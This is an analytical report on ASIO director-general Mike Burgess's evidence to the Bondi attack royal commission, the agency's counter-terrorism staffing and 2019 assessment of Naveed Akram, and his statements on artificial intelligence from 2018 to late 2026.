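In the June 2026 assessment, Burgess added that the number of officers on counter-terrorism in 2025 was "almost double" the number in 2005. This comparison leaves out the years in dispute. If ASIO had built up a much larger counter-terrorism staff by the mid-2010s and then cut it, the 2025 number could still be almost double that of 2005. Burgess said that counter-terrorism resources grew after August 2024 and were still growing in the months before Bondi, but he gave no numbers for that period or for 2020 to 2024. His figure is also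 hard to reconcile with the ABC's. If counter-terrorism took 70 per cent of ASIO's staff in 2005 and at most 40 per cent in 2025, ASIO would have had to more than triple in size for the number of counter-terrorism officers to double. The two figures probably measure different things. Burgess also cautioned that twice the staff does not mean twice the intelligence.

It is also unclear who decided on the split. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said the government sets the total and the agencies divide it according to their own view of the risks, as quoted in QOSHE's *The inconvenient facts of the intelligence funding blame game* (2026). Burgess attributed the shift to "the system". The government then cited cabinet confidentiality to try to withhold passages on counter-terrorism resources from his written evidence. Bell ruled that she needed to see them, though the public will not. If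 cabinet papers are relevant to the question, ministers probably had more to do with the split than Burke indicated.

### Facing every threat at once

Burgess replied more broadly in June 2026 that a security service cannot "simplistically pivot from single threat to single threat". To illustrate, he opened the red notebook where he records his decisions and picked a week at random. ASIO had more than 40 priority terrorism cases that week. One concerned a 15-year-old who wanted to blow up a school, and another concerned a 20-year-old with a detailed written attack plan.

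In the same week, his officers were helping the man a foreign government had been pressing to return for ten years, and they had identified two people who directed the arson attacks for Iran. They were also dealing with state hackers inside a critical infrastructure provider's network. The hackers had stolen users' login details, including those of the IT staff who guarded the network, and ASIO judged that they were preparing to cripple it at a time of their choosing. In the fourth case, a foreign spy posing as a consultant had paid an Australian official for two harmless reports, then offered money for secrets about AUKUS, the defence pact with Britain and the United States. The official reported the approach and handed over the money. Burgess asked his audience which of these cases ASIO could safely ignore.

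The Iranian case best supports Burgess's position. Burning down a synagogue on a foreign government's orders is arson, foreign interference and terrorism. A counter-intelligence team led the investigation, with help from counter-terrorism officers. If ASIO had cut its work against foreign states to concentrate on Islamic State, it might have missed Iran's part in the attacks.

None of this shows how many officers each threat should get. Burgess said in June that he did not believe the major threats could be ranked, but in 2023 he had ranked them and said the top one demanded more resources. ASIO has limited staff, so any division of officers among the threats amounts to a ranking, whether or not ASIO publishes it.

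### The 2019 assessment

ASIO assessed Naveed Akram in 2019 because of his associations with an Islamic State cell, and concluded that he was not a threat. Jonathon Duniam, the opposition's home affairs spokesperson, said in *Resourcing Failures and Warnings Unheeded under Albanese Government* that Naveed went on a watchlist in October 2019 and came off it six months later. The journalist Sharri Markson reported that ASIO also interviewed Naveed's father, Sajid, several times, and that the two men may have tried to enter Afghanistan in late 2022 or early 2023. According to Patrick, in *Royal commission asks ASIO chief softball questions over Bondi massacre*, Sajid applied for a hunter's licence in 2020, received it in 2023 and bought his guns legally. In the month before the attack, the two men travelled to a part of the Philippines where Islamic State had once been strong.

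Even if ASIO was right about the Akrams in 2019, it could still have failed by not looking at them again. After raising the threat level in August 2024, it reopened some old files on people with a violent ideology whom it had judged unlikely to act. But it went back only 12 months, which would have excluded a case from 2019. When Lancaster asked why, Burgess called it a judgement that depended partly on where ASIO had its resources. His answer links the Akram case to the argument about staff. A longer search might also have missed them, because ASIO had concluded in 2019 that they did not hold violent extremist views.

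Burgess defended the assessment in ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026). Immediately after the attack, he had commissioned someone from outside ASIO, with full access to its records, to review its decisions about Naveed Akram. Based on that review, ASIO stood by its finding that the Akrams did not adhere to violent extremism or intend to engage in it "at that time", and Burgess called many of the criticisms baseless. He warned that what looks obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious to the officers making the decisions. The alleged attackers also seemed to have taken great care to hide their plans. He called the failure to discover those plans a matter of grave regret and said ASIO would own any mistakes the commission found.

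An outside reviewer is better than none, but Burgess himself commissioned the review and its text is classified, so only the commission can test it. The conclusion he made public also covers only 2019, leaving out the gun licence, the travel and the years in which nobody reopened the file. Aaron Patrick of The Nightly complained that Burgess spent 90 minutes in the witness box in May without being asked about the two men. The commission had scheduled closed hearings for that week, and with a murder trial pending it could hardly have examined the evidence in public.

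### Warnings and the threat scale

ASIO had warned of attacks like the one at Bondi. In October 2025, after an attack on a synagogue in Manchester, it told federal and state bodies in a memo that Jewish holy days were attractive targets for extremists. In its December holiday assessment, it said that the most likely attack would be on a crowded place, with little or no warning. Patrick dismissed the October memo as stating the obvious and giving police nothing they could act on.

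New South Wales police had a more specific warning from the Community Security Group, which protects Jewish events. The group had listed the Bondi celebration as a major open-air event of concern and asked for officers to stay throughout. Police decided to send occasional patrols instead, although four officers were in the park when the shooting began. The police had not prepared a threat assessment for the event, and a senior officer told the commission that she now thought one would be a good idea. The group had not sent its warning to ASIO.

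Burgess now thinks the threat scale is inadequate. The level above "probable" is "expected", and ASIO can move to it only with intelligence about a specific attack. Burgess told the commission that the risk was at the upper end of "probable" and the environment "a lot hotter" than when he raised the level in 2024, but the scale cannot show this. In the June speech he compared the problem to climate change, which makes extreme weather more likely, though no one can predict from it where the next storm will be. He said the system was not designed for such a situation, but he did not set out a replacement.

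A step between "probable" and "expected" would describe the danger more accurately, though it might not make anyone safer. The rise in the threat level in August 2024 led New South Wales police to update their general assessment of crowded places, but governments changed nothing in the wider counter-terrorism system, according to Curtis's account of Bell's findings in *Bondi terror royal commission hands down 14 recommendations*.

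### Counting foiled plots

Burgess often cites foiled attacks. In February 2026 he said that ASIO and the police had disrupted 28 major terrorism plots since September 2014, and by June the number was 31. He also counted 14 significant terrorism-related cases resolved since Bondi, a broader category than major plots.

The total is good evidence that the agencies regularly find people preparing violence. An increase of three in about four months, after an average of two or three a year, also fits his claim that the danger is growing. But the number is small and depends on when ASIO counts a plot as foiled. The public does not know what makes a plot "major", how many would have gone ahead, or how much of the credit belongs to the police. Above all, the count leaves out the plots that nobody found. Gunaratna puts the number of terrorist attacks in Australia at about a dozen. More foiled plots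 could mean either that ASIO is getting better at finding them or that there are more to find.

### What the royal commission has still to decide

Bell's interim report made 14 recommendations, five of them confidential. One was to review the teams in which ASIO works with federal and state police on terrorism, with particular attention to New South Wales. Bell found that existing laws had not stopped the agencies from taking action that might have prevented the attack. She reached no conclusion on whether the agencies had performed well enough, because that would have required closed hearings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless said the report made clear that there had been "no inadequacy" on the agencies' part in preventing terrorism. The opposition also overstated the findings when it said the commission had confirmed failures to act on known intelligence.

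The commission finished its public hearings on 26 August 2026, after hearing 348 witnesses over 62 days. Its final report is due on 18 December. Bell asked for four more days so that the report would not overshadow the first anniversary of the attack, according to SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026). She has seen the staffing and funding figures that Burgess could not give in public, as well as the review of the 2019 assessment. It is uncertain how much of her reasoning Australians will be able to read, because parts of every chapter of the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) were kept secret.

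## What Burgess has said about artificial intelligence

Burgess has given one speech entirely about artificial intelligence (AI), in 2018, when he headed ASD. In his main ASIO speeches of 2025 and 2026, he discussed AI in a sentence or two at a time, mostly as something that would help Australia's adversaries do what they were already doing.

### Hype and control, 2018

In his 2018 speech to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, given on 2 July, Burgess called himself an "enthusiastic amateur" who had explored neural networks earlier in his career. He counted machine learning, data mining and automation as AI because ASD cared more about effects than definitions. He thought AI was important, and for that reason found much of the hype unhelpful. The field reminded him of the early days of materials science, when people knew that something worked but not fully why.

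The one use Burgess described from experience was in network defence. He said he had been involved in successfully using unsupervised machine learning, in which a program learns what normal traffic looks like, without labelled examples of attacks, and flags whatever departs from it. He said software finds anomalies in network data far better than a person can, but he named no organisation and gave no results. An anomaly may be harmless, so somebody still has to check what the program flags.

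He was more cautious about letting computers make decisions. A computer can offer options to an analyst, who then chooses. It can also act by itself and inform a human who can override it, as a pilot can with an autopilot. Or it can decide everything and ignore the human, which Burgess called "a little scary" in a world run by software. He asked how anyone could be sure that such a system's decisions were right, and whether people could still challenge them. These were general observations about how much authority people should give computers. In his 2025 and 2026 threat assessments, he did not discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, or regulation of the developers.

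Burgess was blunter four weeks later at the SINET61 conference in Melbourne. "AI is a great example of this – peak hype comes to mind," he said, according to iTnews' *ASD chief unloads on AI hype*. He wanted his audience, people who buy and run security systems, to plan one and five years ahead instead of thinking about the next product. They should know what mattered to their business and customers, and keep up basic security. Managing the risk, he said, "isn't rocket science". The advice follows from his view that most intrusions exploit a known problem with a known fix. A firm that has not patched its software therefore gains little from buying a clever detector.

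"Peak hype" came far too early as a judgement of the technology. In October 2026 Burgess's former agency, ASD, called AI an "unprecedented" threat (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*, 2026).

### The outlook to 2030

In *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, Burgess (2025) declassified parts of ASIO's security outlook to 2030. The service's Futures Team had prepared the outlook from secret intelligence, public sources and expert advice. The outlook contained forecasts about AI in three areas.

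On espionage and foreign interference, Burgess expected foreign services to have more personal data online to collect and analyse with AI. He did not say what they would do with the analysis, but one possibility is to expand the kind of approaches the "A-team" made on networking sites. Software could identify people with access to secrets, match their profiles with other data and draft the messages, so the same number of spies could approach many more people. Burgess did not say that the A-team had used AI.

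The second forecast was that AI would enable disinformation and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people), which would promote false narratives, undermine facts and erode trust in institutions. Elsewhere in the speech Burgess said that false information could inflame tensions over foreign conflicts, and that Australia should expect spikes in communal violence. Together these claims link AI to violence, but AI's role is to make fakes easy to produce. Whether violence follows depends on whether people believe the fakes and act on them, and Burgess gave no evidence on either. He also said that trust was already declining, so AI can at most be making an existing problem worse.

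The third forecast was about teenagers. By 2030, a generation that grew up entirely online will reach the age at which people are most easily radicalised. Burgess said that if technology stayed on its current path, extremist material would be easier to find, and "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it easier for the material to find "vulnerable adolescent minds". He did not explain how, but recommendation systems generally predict what will hold a user's attention and adjust to how the user responds. A boy who lingers on one violent video may then be shown more without searching for them.

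Burgess supported this with a review of ASIO's counter-terrorism cases since 2013. The median age of minors when first investigated was 15, about 85 per cent of them were male, and fewer than 17 per cent were born overseas. Radicalisation that once took months or years could now take days or weeks. He also described a 12-year-old neo-Nazi in the United States who talked online about livestreaming a school shooting and then attacking a place of worship. ASIO officers working undercover on a social networking site found the child and alerted their American counterparts, who intervened. The figures and the case are good evidence that children radicalise online, but they do not show how much algorithms contribute. Burgess did not say that AI played any part in the American case.

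Burgess gave no probability or quantity for any of the three forecasts, so they are hard to prove wrong. He listed earlier ASIO forecasts that had come true, such as the growth of racist extremism and the radicalisation of young Australians. He conceded that the forecasts were "not always 100% right" but did not name one that had failed. Even a list that included any failures would be better evidence of ASIO's grasp of social trends than of technology.

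Burgess called cyber-enabled sabotage a more acute concern for Australia than physical attacks, but he did not mention AI when he discussed sabotage. He said more generally that advances in technology were accelerating almost all the trends he described. Still, in late 2026 the clearest evidence of AI helping attackers came from hacking.

Nine months later, in a lecture at the Lowy Institute, Burgess said that the internet incubates grievance, social media accelerates extremism and AI worsens disinformation, according to the institute's summary, *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025). He was now describing AI's present effects in general terms rather than forecasting them, and he tied AI to disinformation, not directly to radicalisation. The lecture included actual cases of deception, among them Russian disinformation and fake terrorist propaganda made by an unknown state. The summary does not link either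 to AI, and states were producing both long before AI could help.

### ASIO's own use of AI

In the June 2026 threat assessment, Burgess said that ASIO was "aggressively adopting new tools and techniques", including AI. He did not say what the tools were or what they had achieved, and he did not mention AI elsewhere in the speech, whose text Gunaratna reproduced. The day before the speech, Defence Minister Richard Marles had discussed a statement on AI by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, in the Minister for Defence's *Television Interview, ABC News Breakfast* (2026).

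The rest of the speech suggests why ASIO wants such tools. Burgess said even "a vast army" of officers might not find someone who had radicalised online and used encrypted messages. He also welcomed government funding for a counter-terrorism online centre run by ASIO and the federal police. Software can go through far more public posts than officers can, but it cannot read messages ASIO cannot decrypt. Burgess does not expect it to replace informants. In 2025 he said human sources were as critical as in the Cold War because they can ask questions, draw inferences and get around technical barriers.

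A security service that searches a large population for a few dangerous people will also flag many innocent ones. Suppose a program screens a million people, 100 of whom are planning violence, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of the plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will be dangerous. Since ASIO can start looking into someone without probable cause, an innocent person could be investigated because of a program's mistake and never find out. AI also removes a practical protection, since a service that must pay officers to watch people cannot watch very many.

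The Australian Federal Police acknowledged part of the problem in an October 2026 submission to a parliamentary committee. Deputy commissioner Ian McCartney wrote that police use of AI raised questions about privacy and the reliability of evidence. He called "robust governance, transparency, and accountability" essential to public trust, as quoted in Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026). The police at least have to defend their evidence in court if they charge someone, while most of ASIO's work never reaches court.

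The legal limits that Burgess cites apply to all of ASIO's work, and he did not offer them as a reply to worries about AI. In 2025 he pointed out that the ASIO Act confines the service to seven subjects: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to border integrity. In June 2026 he said that ASIO was "enabled and constrained by the law" and that its actions must be proportionate to the threat.

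The list of subjects would stop ASIO from using AI to look for tax cheats, but it allows a search for possible terrorists among a million people. Proportionality is more relevant, though it is hard to apply when a program intrudes slightly on many people rather than deeply on one. The distinctions Burgess drew in 2018 would help here. If ASIO's software only offers leads to an analyst, the analyst can catch its mistakes before anyone acts on them, provided he or she has the time and does not simply trust the software. Burgess did not say in June how much ASIO leaves to the software. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can find out, but would need to test the programs as well as read the files.

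### The data centre warning

On 22 November 2026, The Star's *Australia spy chief warns of data centre, AI risks* reported that Burgess had told The Age that data centres and AI could expose Australia to foreign interference. Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*, which drew on the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, gave more of his reasoning. Burgess was worried about facilities whose real owner or source of funding is unclear, because a foreign state could secretly invest in one and gain control of it. That would give the state physical or remote access to the equipment and to information belonging to citizens and government agencies.

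Burgess presented this as a hypothetical, and the reports mention no Australian data centre where it has happened. Marles said he shared the concern, and Information Age reported that the Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, had also raised it. Astro Awani also cited research by Transparency International Australia, which counted 119 meetings in three years between executives of ten large data centre companies and officials in four states and the Australian Capital Territory. The companies had used at least 64 lobbyists, 29 of them former ministers. This is evidence that the industry has good access to government, but not that a foreign state secretly owns part of it.

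The argument resembles ASD's advice on 5G, since in both cases the danger comes from whoever controls the equipment. The owner of a building cannot necessarily read the data inside, because customers can encrypt stored files and keep the keys elsewhere. But computers normally have to decrypt data to work on it, and AI services process enormous amounts of it. Encryption also cannot stop the owner from switching the machines off. Australia had recently seen how much can depend on one company. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that a single fault at Microsoft in mid-November had disrupted the federal police, health services and ASIO itself.

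### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

The main Australian warnings about AI and hacking in 2026 came from ASD, which Burgess no longer runs. In September its head, Abigail Bradshaw, said attackers could use AI to exploit outdated technology in governments and businesses. She wanted organisations to use AI to defend themselves, and said Australia lacked a formal early warning system for AI threats like the one it has for cyber threats, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). In October ASD warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale. The Straits Times reported that the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 per cent. That number also depends on how readily ASD issues warnings, so attacks may have grown by more or less than 80 per cent.

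On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, as hackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On the same day, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Senate that AI was making foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise", but she was speaking generally and cited no case.

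The British finding supports Burgess's broad claim that technology accelerates existing threats, and his 2018 advice to put basic security first. It does not test his forecasts about disinformation and teenagers, which concern what people believe rather than network security.

The finding also covers only the attacks the centre saw, and patient state hackers try not to be seen. Patching would not have stopped the intruders Burgess described in June once they could log in with stolen staff passwords, though he did not say they had used AI. SC Media's *ASIO establishes dedicated teams to counter nation-state cyber sabotage* (2026) reported that ASIO has set up dedicated teams to counter cyber sabotage by nation states.

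The old remedies still work against ordinary attacks, but defenders have less time to apply them. In 2011 Burgess's agency wanted high-risk flaws in operating systems patched within two days. If attackers can use AI to find and exploit a flaw within hours, an organisation that patches within two days may still be too late.
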